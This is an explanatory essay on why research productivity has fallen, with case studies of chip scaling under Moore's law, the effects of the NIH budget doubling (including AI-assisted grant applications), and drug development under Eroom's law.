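For about half a century, the number of transistors on a computer chip, the tiny electrical switches that let it do its work, has doubled roughly every two years. This pattern is called Moore's law after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who noticed a yearly doubling in 1965 and revised his forecast to two years in 1975. Chip makers kept up the pace by overcoming one technical limit after another, which took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Some economists conclude that ideas are getting harder to find. Others think companies find ideas as easily as ever, but a later step holds back growth. Cheap cognitive labour would help much more if ideas are getting harder to find than if a later step is the constraint.

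### One limit after another

In the 1950s engineers joined separate components by hand, so the number of connections limited how complex a machine could be. The integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce invented independently in 1958 and 1959, put the components and their wiring on one piece of material. The size of the transistors then became the limit. Manufacturers print transistors by lithography, projecting a pattern of light onto a coated silicon wafer, and finer patterns fit more of them into the same area. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Doubling that every two years for 43 years gives about 7 billion, close to the number in the largest processors of 2014.

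Shrinking transistors used to make them faster without making the chip hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed in 1974 that if engineers halve a transistor's dimensions and its voltage, it switches about twice as fast on a quarter of the power. Four of them fit into the old space, so the chip uses no more power. This stopped working in the mid-2000s. Voltages had fallen from 5 volts to little more than 1, and below that transistors leaked too much current when switched off, so heat became the limit on speed. Intel dropped its plans for a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004, and ordinary processors still run at only about 3 to 6 gigahertz.

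Chip makers responded by putting several processors, called cores, on each chip. Programmers then had to divide the work among the cores. By Amdahl's law, a program that can spread 90% of its work across cores runs at most 4.7 times faster on eight cores than on one, and never more than 10 times faster on any number. Graphics processors, which have thousands of simple cores, suit the few tasks that can be divided almost completely. Training neural networks is one of these tasks, so computing power has become a main input to AI research.

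Faster processors also spent more of their time waiting for data. In the 1980s and 1990s, processor speed rose by roughly 50% a year, while the delay in fetching data from main memory fell by less than 10% a year. Designers added caches, small fast memories on the chip that hold recently used data. Caches help little when a program works through far more data than they can hold, as large AI models do. The limit is then how much data can reach the processor each second, so manufacturers now stack memory chips beside it, which is expensive.

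Wires have more resistance as they get thinner. By the late 1990s, delays in aluminium wires threatened to cancel out the gains from faster transistors, so IBM led a switch to copper. Copper loses much of its advantage in wires only tens of nanometres wide. Intel has since moved the power wires to the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front.

Meanwhile, the wavelength of light had become a limit on density. Manufacturers were printing features much smaller than the 193-nanometre wavelength of the ultraviolet light they used. They sharpened the image by putting water between the lens and the wafer, and later printed single layers in several passes, which added cost and errors. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. They make the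 light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second. For years the light was too dim to print wafers quickly enough. Volume production began around 2019, more than thirty years after the first experiments. Cost is now a serious constraint, since the newest machines sell for more than $350 million each and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them.

### How much research a doubling takes

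Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a fixed percentage rate. They use the growth-rate form of the idea production function, where growth is research productivity times the number of researchers, but they count "effective" researchers, which is total research spending divided by a typical researcher's pay. Clancy gives an example in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD. An industry that spends $20 million when scientists earn $20,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, and so does one that spends $80 million when they earn $80,000. The number isn't a headcount, because some of the money goes on equipment and materials.

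Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers. They used patents to estimate how much of the spending at conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba went to chips, then divided the total by the average income of American men with a degree. This gave the 18-fold rise in research effort between 1971 and 2014.

Doubling every two years is growth of about 35% a year with continuous compounding. Research productivity is this growth rate divided by research effort. If effort in 1971 counts as 1, effort in 2014 was 18, so productivity fell from 35 to 1.9. It fell by an average of 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. If productivity had stayed constant, 18 times the effort would have doubled the number of transistors about every 40 days.

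The factor of 18 depends on which spending is counted, and other reasonable choices give between 8 and 26. Counting Intel alone gives 347, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Missing records from small early firms would exaggerate the rise. Researchers may also duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the ideas they produce. If output rises only with the three-quarter power of effort, a value that Bloom and colleagues also try, 18 times the effort has only about 9 times the effect, and research productivity has fallen by a factor of about 9.

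Some critics object to measuring progress in percentages. Clancy points out that American corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year between 1980 and 2008, with roughly constant research. Progress was steady in bushels, but growth slowed from 1.5% to 1% a year. The choice of measure matters enormously for chips. A 2014 chip had about 3 million times as many transistors as a 1971 chip, so each unit of research effort was adding about 165,000 times as many transistors a year as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Percentages still seem the better measure here, because a thousand extra transistors transformed a chip in 1971 but would make no difference to one today.

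Another objection is that transistor counts leave out other improvements. Kressel, writing in the same OECD volume as Clancy, agrees that doubling the count has become harder but notes that much chip research now aims to save energy. This is a fair point about recent years, but the count leaves out earlier benefits too, since each doubling before the mid-2000s also made processors faster without producing more heat.

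### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation for other fields, with a different measure of progress in each:

| Measure of progress | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn yield, counting seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23 times | Fell 52-fold |
| Corn yield, counting crop protection too | 1969–2009 | 5 times | Fell 12-fold |
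| Cotton yield, counting crop protection too | 1969–2009 | 1.7 times | Rose 1.7-fold |
| Years of life saved from cancer, per publication | 1975–2006 | 3.5 times | Fell 1.2-fold |
| Years of life saved from cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | 14 times | Fell 5-fold |
| Total factor productivity of the US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 times | Fell 41-fold |

Most of the falls in research productivity are large. New drugs per unit of research effort, for example, fell about fivefold between 1970 and 2014. But the size of the falls depends heavily on what counts as research. The cancer figures are the least convincing because they measure effort by publications and trials, and researchers may publish more papers for the same work. Productivity in cancer research also rose until the mid-1980s before it fell.

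Research productivity has fallen 41-fold across the whole economy, not just within individual technologies. It could have held steady overall if new technologies had made up for diminishing returns in old ones, as when engine makers moved from steam to electricity. Slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two in the fall, and the rest comes from the extra research that went into producing that growth.

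### The burden of knowledge

One possible reason is that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute, as Benjamin Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*. (He is not the Charles Jones who worked with Bloom.) People are born knowing nothing and learn at a limited rate, so as knowledge accumulates, new researchers must either study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or learn a narrower field, which makes them depend on colleagues.

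Intel's first microprocessor needed such a team. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out its architecture but didn't know how to turn it into a working chip. Malone, a historian of the microprocessor whom Jones quotes, thinks Federico Faggin was perhaps the only person in the world who knew how.

Jones looked for the same pattern in US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 technical fields. Inventors' average age at their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between patents.

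Inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge worked in larger teams and specialised more, but they were not older at their first patent. The average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of the 36 fields. Jones argues that fewer people would enter a field that required many more years of study for the same income, so people in fields with more knowledge specialise more instead of studying longer. The evidence on age is the weakest, because Jones found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors searched for, and they were not a random sample. Teams may also have grown for other reasons, such as cheaper communication.

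AI might ease this burden because developers can copy a trained model, while every new person has to start from nothing. A model trained on the literature of many specialities could help a chip architect with the parts of a design that once needed someone like Faggin. It would help less with what engineers learn by running a factory and never write down, and people must still understand a design well enough to check it. It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from the burden of knowledge, because in Jones's model the burden slows growth in much the same way as running out of easy discoveries does. We therefore can't tell from the 18-fold rise in chip research how much it would help to make researchers better informed.

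### Counting patents instead

Bloom and colleagues use growth to infer how many new ideas researchers find, so anything that stops a good idea from raising output looks like a failure to find one. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of researchers who keep breeding better seeds that farmers don't buy. Yields stagnate, and the research looks unproductive.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, therefore split the question in two, asking how many patents companies get from their research and then how much companies grow as they add patents. Their panel runs from 1977 to 2021 and links patents to Census Bureau records on nearly all private American employers outside farming. Many earlier studies used only publicly traded companies, whose share of patents fell from 63% to 55% over the period.

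Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose by about 50%, although they fell among listed companies. A company that raised its research spending by 10% later got about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6% more in the 2010s.

Companies that added patents faster also grew faster, and this link did not weaken over time. When a company's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points more over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points more in 1977–1982 and 3.7 points more in 2012–2017. However, after controlling for patents, size and age, average growth declined from the early 1990s and ended close to its late-1970s level.

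Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because companies keep some inventions secret, patent others mainly to block rivals, and respond to changes in patent law. Fort and colleagues therefore also count citations by other companies, and "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Citations per research dollar rose until they levelled off in the last decade of the data. Breakthroughs per dollar surged during the personal computer and internet boom, then dropped, but ended above their starting level. These checks make it unlikely that companies are just filing more trivial patents, although they don't cover ideas that nobody patents. However, after controlling for research spending, the average number of patents per company fell over time, one of only two clear declines among 18 such tests.

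The two studies' findings differ less than their titles suggest. Research spending in the panel nearly tripled, yet the sales growth that Fort and colleagues attribute to patents stayed between 1 and 4 percentage points in every five-year period, with no upward trend. A dollar of research therefore still bought less percentage growth than before, much as Bloom and colleagues found. Fort and colleagues suggest several reasons why growth did not rise with spending. A larger number of new patents each year does not necessarily make the total stock grow faster, inventions come in bursts, and the panel leaves out sales by American companies' foreign operations.

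### If the limit comes after the idea

Fort and colleagues do not identify what has slowed growth since the 1990s, but they suspect that ideas spread less from one company to another, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping rivals out. Companies with more than 10,000 workers held 59% of breakthrough patents in the 1990s and about 70% in the 2010s. The Asterisk essay emphasises weak competition more, citing evidence that less productive companies have gained market share from more productive ones. EIG, the research group where Goldschlag works, adds that slower growth in the labour force has reduced the number of new companies. Growth could also be slower because companies need time to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electric motors.

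If any of these is the binding constraint, AI systems that produce many more ideas would raise growth by less than the number of ideas suggests. They would probably still raise it somewhat. Patents predict about a quarter of the sales growth of patenting companies between 1977 and 2017, although these companies may have taken some of those sales from rivals.

Slow adoption is a poor explanation for the chip figures, because Bloom and colleagues count transistors on chips that companies sell, and customers have usually been quick to buy denser ones. The extra effort must have gone into the research itself, whether because the problems were harder, engineers had more to learn or companies duplicated each other's work. Research effort rose 18-fold over the 21 or so doublings between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling took an average of about 14% more effort than the one before. Cheap cognitive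 labour could supply that increase for many more doublings if chip research consisted only of thinking, but much of the spending goes on equipment, materials and test runs.

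## Doubling the budget for US medical research: from money to people and time

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the annual budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US biomedical research, from about $13.7 billion to about $27 billion. Universities built laboratories and took on more trainees. The budget then stopped growing, and more scientists had to compete for it. Within about two years, an applicant's chance of winning a grant fell by roughly a third, and scientists spent more of their time applying for grants. AI has since made proposals much easier to write, and funders now struggle to review them all.

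### The doubling and the freeze

NIH's success rate is the number of applications it funds in a year divided by the number it reviews. *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* (Berg 2026) compares this rate with the budget since 1990. The success rate rose a little during the doubling, fell from above 30% to 20% or less soon afterwards, and has stayed close to that level. Applications increased throughout, but fastest just after the doubling ended. Adjusted for the rising cost of research, the budget shrank for about a decade after 2003. Later increases brought it almost back to its 2003 level, but the success rate did not recover because NIH now had so many more applications.

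Universities expanded partly because NIH's rules rewarded them for it, as Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues (2014) explain in *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws*. Harold Varmus, a co-author, directed NIH when the doubling began. A grant could pay a professor's salary, and the government also paid the university's overheads, which could include the cost of debt on new buildings. Many universities therefore hired researchers whose salaries depended on the next grant. By 2014 US biomedical research had more than 40,000 postdoctoral fellows, who hold doctorates but work in someone else's laboratory. Only about 20% of recent PhDs had academic posts.

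Young scientists also waited longer for their own grants. In 1980, new faculty members waited about a year for their first federal grant. By 2014 they waited four to five years, and they were almost 42 when they got their first NIH grant. The doubling can't explain all of this. *NIH Awards Record 1,648 Early-Career Investigator Grants* (2026), an agency news release, reports an average age at first major grant of 38 in 1995 and 42 in 2025, so it has hardly risen since 2014. The burden of knowledge may be one reason scientists start their careers later, but it does not easily explain why people who already have a faculty job wait so much longer for a grant.

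### Why more money led to more competition

Training a scientist takes about ten years, so a sudden increase in funding can at first buy only more of existing scientists' time. The economist Austan Goolsbee estimated in 1998 that increases in US government research spending had significantly raised the pay of scientists and engineers, especially in defence fields such as aeronautical engineering. Part of the extra money therefore bought the same work at a higher price. Goolsbee concluded that economists who ignored this had overestimated the effect of research spending by 30 to 50%.

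Biomedical laboratories avoided some of this problem by hiring low-paid trainees, many of them from abroad. But many of those trainees later wanted laboratories and grants of their own. A graduate student who started in 2000 might apply for a first major grant in 2012, long after the budget had stopped growing. Alberts and colleagues add that most successful biomedical scientists train far more people than are needed to replace them, so the number of applicants tends to grow even when funding doesn't.

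The surge in applications just after 2003 came too early to be from those students. It probably came from faculty whom universities had hired during the doubling, and from scientists who applied more often because their odds had worsened.

Suppose an agency awards 1,000 grants a year and receives 3,000 applications, and that applications then grow by 6% a year while funding stays the same:

| | At the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
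|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 3,000 | 4,015 | 5,373 |
| Grants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Success rate | 33% | 25% | 19% |

If the agency doubled its grants to 2,000 in the tenth year, the success rate would rise to 37%. With applications still growing by 6% a year, it would fall back to 19% twelve years later, or sooner if the extra grants also paid for more trainees.

The end of rapid growth also reduces the number of new grants directly. Suppose the agency pays for four-year grants one year at a time, and its budget grows by 15% a year, about the pace of the doubling. It starts 100 grants in the first year, 115 in the second, 132 in the third and 152 in the fourth, and then has 499 to pay for. If the budget stays the same in the fifth year, only the first 100 grants have ended, so the agency can start only 100 new ones. That is a third fewer than the year before, although nobody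 has cut its budget. (NIH's budget still grew slightly just after 2003, so its own drop was smaller.)

### What the extra money produced

In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen concluded that the doubling did not appear to have produced a dramatic outpouring of high-quality research. They also found that it had worsened some existing problems, especially for younger scientists.

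But there is good evidence that NIH funding in general leads to more patents and drugs. NIH's review committees each cover a scientific topic, while separate institutes pay for research on particular diseases. As a result, one research area sometimes gets more money than another with equally good applications. In 2019 the economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues used these nearly accidental differences to estimate that an extra $10 million of NIH funding leads to about 2.7 additional patents by private companies.

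In 2025 Azoulay and another group of colleagues identified the grants that NIH would probably not have made if its budget had been 40% smaller. Of 557 drugs that US regulators approved between 2000 and 2023, about half had patents that cited research from those grants. A citation does not prove that the drug depended on the research, so this is weaker evidence than the patent estimate. Margaret Blume-Kohout, another economist, found in 2012 that a lasting 10% increase in NIH funding for a disease raised the number of drugs for it entering early human trials by about 4.5%, after a delay of up to 12 years. Blume-Kohout found no such increase in late-stage trials, which cost far more.

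These findings are compatible with the doubling having had disappointing results. The patent estimate compares research areas that gained money with areas that did not. An area that gets more than its neighbours can attract their scientists, but when the whole budget doubles in five years, there are far fewer spare scientists to attract. Because of the long delay, Freeman and Van Reenen, who wrote only a few years after the doubling ended, also could not have seen most of the drugs that came out of it.

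### The time it takes to get and keep a grant

The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of US universities and funding agencies, surveyed researchers with federal grants in 2005, 2012 and 2018. Respondents reported spending 42% of their time for federally funded research on proposals, reports and other administration in the first two surveys, and 44% in the third. Researchers who resent paperwork may have been more likely to respond. The hours that professors reported to Bertolotti and colleagues imply a share between 20% (one day a week for a full-time researcher) and 39%, depending on how much of their administrative work concerns research.

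Danielle Herbert and colleagues estimated that Australian scientists spent about 550 working years on 3,727 proposals to the country's main medical research funder in 2012, or about 34 working days per proposal. Roughly four in five proposals failed. At 34 days per proposal, the scientists in the example above would at first spend 102 days on proposals for every grant awarded, and 183 days ten years later.

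*The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) estimates that applying for grants and reviewing the applications in Britain cost 13% of the value of the grants awarded. The UK research councils reached the same figure in 2006. Only 11% of the people surveyed responded, so the exact figure is uncertain. Applicants bore 89% of the cost, and reviewers and funders together bore the rest, about 1.4% of the grants' value. A funder can therefore save much more of scientists' time by asking for shorter proposals, or by discouraging hopeless ones, than by making its own offices more efficient. Some of the time applicants spend is useful, though, because writing a proposal can improve the research plan.

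Pollitt and colleagues also quote a satire that the physicist Leo Szilard wrote in 1948, about a rich man who wants to slow science down. Szilard's narrator advises him to set up a foundation that awards grants by committee. The best scientists will be busy judging applications, and the others will choose projects that are sure to produce publishable results. Alberts and colleagues likewise think that low success rates for NIH grant applications have made both applicants and reviewers too cautious.

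Longer and less restrictive funding may help. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, funds scientists for seven years at a time (five at the time of the study below) and lets them change direction, while a standard NIH grant pays for a particular project. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared Hughes investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had similar early careers. The Hughes investigators published 39% more papers, and 96% more papers in the most cited 1%. However, they may also have had more money and prestige, and the institute had picked them because it expected them to do well, using information the comparison couldn't fully adjust for.

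The evidence on faster grants is weaker. In April 2020 Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu started Fast Grants, a private fund for Covid-19 research. The application took less than half an hour to complete, and the first applicants got an answer within 48 hours. In a later survey of recipients, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 57% said they normally spent more than a quarter of their time on applications. The survey had no comparison group, and recipients are likely to speak well of a fund that gave them money.

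### Cheaper proposals, more applications

AI can save much of the time spent on a proposal, but it does not add grants or reviewers. If the scientists in the example halved the time per proposal and submitted twice as many, they would spend as much time on proposals as before. The reviewers would have twice as much to read, and the agency would still award 1,000 grants.

NIH (2025) reported evidence that AI had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. From 25 September 2025, NIH therefore limited each investigator to six applications a year, with a few exceptions, and stopped considering applications that AI had substantially developed. The limit was still in force in 2026, when UCSF's *AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* also required investigators to certify that the ideas were their own. The limit affects few people. NIH's *Apply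 Responsibly* (2025) reports that only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024.

The limit has not stopped the growth in applications. *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports that NIH had more than 35,000 applications under review for its January 2027 round even before the small-business deadlines, compared with the previous record of 33,640 for the May 2026 round. Most review committees now discuss only 30 to 35% of applications, instead of about half. Applications in the middle third are not discussed, but they still get written reviews and may win funding.

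NIH does not blame AI for this. It first changed its review process to clear the backlog from a government shutdown in late 2025, and scientists also have other reasons to apply more often. The number of NIH awards fell in fiscal 2025 and again in 2026, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), although NIH spent its whole budget in both years. One likely reason is that NIH now pays for more grants in full at the start, which leaves less money for other new grants that year.

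Other funders have had similar increases. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications to 12 funders rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025, which means they rose by about a third in 2025 alone. The increase over the three years ranged from 14% for a British Academy fellowship to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

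Not all of this is due to AI. Applications for the European Research Council's Starting Grants rose by 60% in one year, from 4,807 to 7,710, and the expected success rate fell from 8.8% to 4.8%. But Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) notes that the council had also opened the scheme to scientists up to ten years after their PhD. It used to accept only those between two and seven years after. Salmon (2026) points out in *the challenges of grant assessment reform* that tighter university finances have added to the pressure in Britain.

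Reviewers also find it harder to tell proposals apart. Only 5% of Marie Curie applications fell below the quality threshold in 2025, down from 20% in 2018, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who analysed the RoRI figures, fear that reviewers will have to make largely arbitrary choices, though they say nobody can yet determine how much AI has contributed. Journals and conferences face a similar surge in submissions.

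Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, looked for signs of AI writing in proposals from two large US universities and in all public awards from NIH and the National Science Foundation. They compared proposals by the same scientist and found that those with more AI text were closer in content to work the agency had recently funded. At NIH, proposals with high AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low use. High use was also followed by about 5% more papers, but no clear increase in highly cited papers. At the National Science Foundation, there was no detectable link between AI use and either funding or papers. These are correlations, and scientists may use AI more for conventional projects. If the NIH link is causal, AI may help individual applicants win funding without making the funded research much better.

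Funders could use AI to review proposals too. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) tested six models on 2,267 British applications. The best model's scores correlated at 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores, while reviewers' scores correlated at 0.24 with one another. The models were small ones that anyone can download, so stronger systems may do better. But reviewers agree so little with one another that agreeing with them is a modest standard for a model to meet.

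One British funder moved faster, using AI to reject half of the applications in a call for cybersecurity research before any person had read them, as Times Higher Education reported in *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, the organisers promised to look at all the applications again.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder, is taking a slower approach. It will first run AI on old applications and compare the results with its reviewers' decisions. From October 2026 it is also letting staff reject some applications early, as a trial, and making more use of a system in which applicants review one another's proposals. That system adds reviewers as applications increase, so each reviewer's workload need not rise, but applicants have an incentive to mark their rivals down.

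Rees and Wilsdon think bans on AI-written proposals are impossible to enforce. They want funders to rely less on the proposal and more on the record of the scientist and the team, with AI helping to compare candidates. This would save applicants and reviewers time, but they acknowledge it could concentrate money on people who have already succeeded. Funders would need another way to judge scientists applying for their first grant.

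## Drug development: cheaper discovery tools and slow clinical trials

Between 1950 and 2010, the tools for finding new drugs became far faster and cheaper, yet the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about a hundredfold. Most of the time and money goes to clinical trials, where more than nine in ten candidates fail. AI has mainly sped up an earlier stage, in which chemists find and refine a molecule. By late 2026, AI-designed molecules seemed to pass their first safety trials unusually often, but US regulators had not approved any.

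### From target to approved drug

A drug project usually starts with a target, often a protein that seems to drive a disease. Chemists screen many molecules for ones that act on the target, then alter the best to reach the right tissue, last long enough in the body and do little harm. After safety tests in animals, Phase I trials check safety and dose in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. Phase II trials, usually in a few hundred patients, give the first real evidence of whether the drug helps them, and Phase III trials test whether the benefit holds in hundreds or thousands more. The regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then reviews the results.

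The table below combines two widely used sources. In 2010, Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated the figures for the stages before human trials. The trade group BIO and its partners calculated the figures for the later stages from the industry's record between 2011 and 2020.

| Stage | Typical time | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 years | 51% |
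| Safety tests in animals | 1 year | 69% |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 91% |

Multiplying the last four pass rates gives 7.9%, so about one in thirteen drugs that enter human trials gets approved.

Trials have not become faster since. The data company IQVIA put the median time for clinical development at 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024 (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and at 10 years in 2025 (IQVIA, 2026). Trials took longer to run in 2025, and the gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months.

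Estimates of the cost of developing a drug vary widely. In 2016 Joseph DiMasi and colleagues put it at $2.6 billion per approved drug, including the cost of failures. Nearly half of that was the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. In 2020 Olivier Wouters and colleagues used public accounts instead of confidential company data and got a median of about $1 billion. In Paul's estimates, finding and refining molecules makes up only a quarter of the money companies actually spend, while trials and review make up two thirds. This may be why extra NIH funding led to more early trials but not more late ones, as Blume-Kohout found.

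### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell, then an investment analyst, and three colleagues showed that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law spelled backwards. Halving every nine years for sixty years is a hundredfold fall. (Bloom and colleagues' fivefold fall for drugs is smaller partly because it starts in 1970 and because they divide spending by researchers' pay, which rose faster than prices.)

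Scannell explains in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the FDA steadily approved 20 to 30 drugs a year until around 2010, while spending per drug kept rising. Discovery tools improved enormously over the same period. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) cite estimates that the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold over the 1980s and 1990s, and that the cost of testing a collection of molecules against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s.

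The 2012 paper offered four explanations. The authors called one the "better than the Beatles" problem. New songs would sell badly if people had to like them more than every old Beatles record and the old records were free. A new drug likewise competes with all the good drugs whose patents have expired. Generic versions of those drugs often cost about a tenth as much as the originals, and generics' share of US prescriptions has risen from about a third in 1994 to over 90%. Companies therefore move to diseases that earlier researchers failed to treat.

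Another explanation was that regulators had become more cautious. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, Congress required companies from 1962 to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe. Regulators have often tightened the rules after a scandal but seldom loosened them when nothing went wrong. The paper also suggested that companies tended to spend too freely on research, adding staff and projects while profits were high. Finally, it suggested that companies were biased towards basic research and brute force. They had come to rely on testing huge numbers of molecules against a single protein, and overestimated how much this improved the odds that a drug would work in patients.

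Nobody has measured how much each explanation contributed. Scannell now puts most weight on cheap generics, which can reduce the return on research even if ideas have not become harder to find. Fort and colleagues similarly argue that growth slows at stages after the idea, though in this case the later obstacle, cheap generics, also benefits patients. Scannell and Bosley also criticise the common claim that researchers have already picked the "low-hanging fruit". People who make this claim often have no measure of how hard the remaining discoveries are except the fall in productivity they are trying to explain.

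The decline stopped around 2010. Annual approvals have roughly doubled since then, and productivity has risen modestly. The gain is somewhat smaller than it looks, because companies have turned to rarer diseases and each new drug has fewer eligible patients. But part of it comes from scientific progress. Genetic tests can now identify patients whose disease has the same simple cause, and laboratory models of such diseases tend to be better at predicting what will happen in people.

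### Cheap genomes and scarce targets

Of these tools, sequencing fell the most in cost. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimated that sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and $525 in 2022, a roughly 180,000-fold drop. If the cost had halved every two years, in line with Moore's law, it would still have been around $74,000 in 2022.

The next bottleneck was interpreting the sequences. In 2010 the geneticist Elaine Mardis was already asking whether the $1,000 genome would require a $100,000 analysis. A typical genome differs from the standard reference at four to five million places, and most of these differences have no known effect. To find the ones that affect health, researchers need health records from many thousands of sequenced people. They then need experiments to show what a gene does and whether a drug should block or boost its activity.

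Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to approval if human genetic evidence supported their target. For example, researchers linked the gene PCSK9 to cholesterol in 2003, and the first drugs that block its protein reached the US market in 2015. But such targets are still scarce, and companies crowd around the ones they trust. *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026) reports figures from Daphne Koller, founder of the drug company insitro, showing that 37 targets accounted for about a quarter of all drug-target pairings in development in 2024. Each of those targets had more than 50 drugs aimed at it.

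### Why a better test can beat more testing

Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model to explain how the tools could improve so much while results got worse. Each candidate has two scores, one from a laboratory test and one for how well it would do in patients. The correlation between the scores is the test's predictive validity. At 1, the test ranks candidates exactly by how well they would do in patients, and at 0 its ranking is useless. Researchers keep the candidates with the best laboratory scores, so testing more candidates lets them be more selective. The model calculates the share of chosen candidates that would work.

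Suppose one molecule in a hundred would work in patients, and a laboratory sends only its top scorer to trials. If both scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the chosen molecule works is:

| Predictive validity | Best of 1,000 molecules | Best of 10,000 molecules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 32% |
| 0.6 | 32% | 49% |

Starting from 1,000 molecules and a test with a validity of 0.5, testing ten times as many molecules helps about as much as raising the validity to 0.6. A top score is partly luck, so a molecule's expected merit in patients is its laboratory score times the validity, which is the correlation between the two. The best of 1,000 scores is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is 3.85 above it, or 19% higher. Raising the validity from 0.5 to 0.6 increases expected merit by 20%. At a validity of 0.1,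 testing ten times as many molecules adds less than half a percentage point to the chance of success, while raising the validity to 0.2 doubles that chance.

Scannell and Bosley find that a gain of 0.1 in a test's validity outweighs a tenfold increase in testing over much of the range they studied, and sometimes a hundredfold increase. The main exception is when the test is already very good and successes are extremely rare. Adding more tests of the same quality is a poor substitute for a better one. In an example where one candidate in ten would succeed, a single test with a validity of 0.9 needs 14 candidates for each success, while three tests in a row with a validity of 0.6 need 70. A second test can even make decisions worse if its results mostly match the first's and it is a poor guide to what happens in patients.

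They suspect that average predictive validity has fallen because good laboratory models fall out of use once they have led to effective drugs. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure led to drugs that worked, those drugs became cheap generics, and companies moved on. The diseases that remain, such as advanced Alzheimer's, have models that almost everyone distrusts. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured the trend. Measuring it would mean giving people many drugs regardless of laboratory results, including drugs that looked useless or harmful.

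If they are right, companies have weak incentives to develop better disease models. A company can patent a molecule, but once a better model has led to a successful trial, competitors can pursue the same drug target without having paid for the model.

Faster laboratory work doesn't solve this problem either. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes a startup called Capable that says it can go from an AI-designed molecule to experimental data in 24 hours. It achieved this mainly by building its own animal facility, getting protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. This speeds up the laboratory stage, but Capable's final test is still in mice, so the value of the data depends on how well mouse results predict human results for the disease in question.

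### AI-designed drugs in trials

In 2024, the Boston Consulting Group published the first estimates of how AI-designed drugs do in trials. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* put their success rate at 80 to 90% in Phase I, based on about two dozen molecules, and at about 40% in Phase II. The Phase II estimate came from four successes out of ten, which is compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 74%.

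A newer comparison also finds an advantage only in Phase I. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that small companies' AI-enabled drugs had a 75% Phase I success rate over the latest three years, well above the rate for other drugs from similar companies. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few drugs had finished Phase III to compare. Roland describes the AI group as relatively small, and industry-wide success rates did not change.

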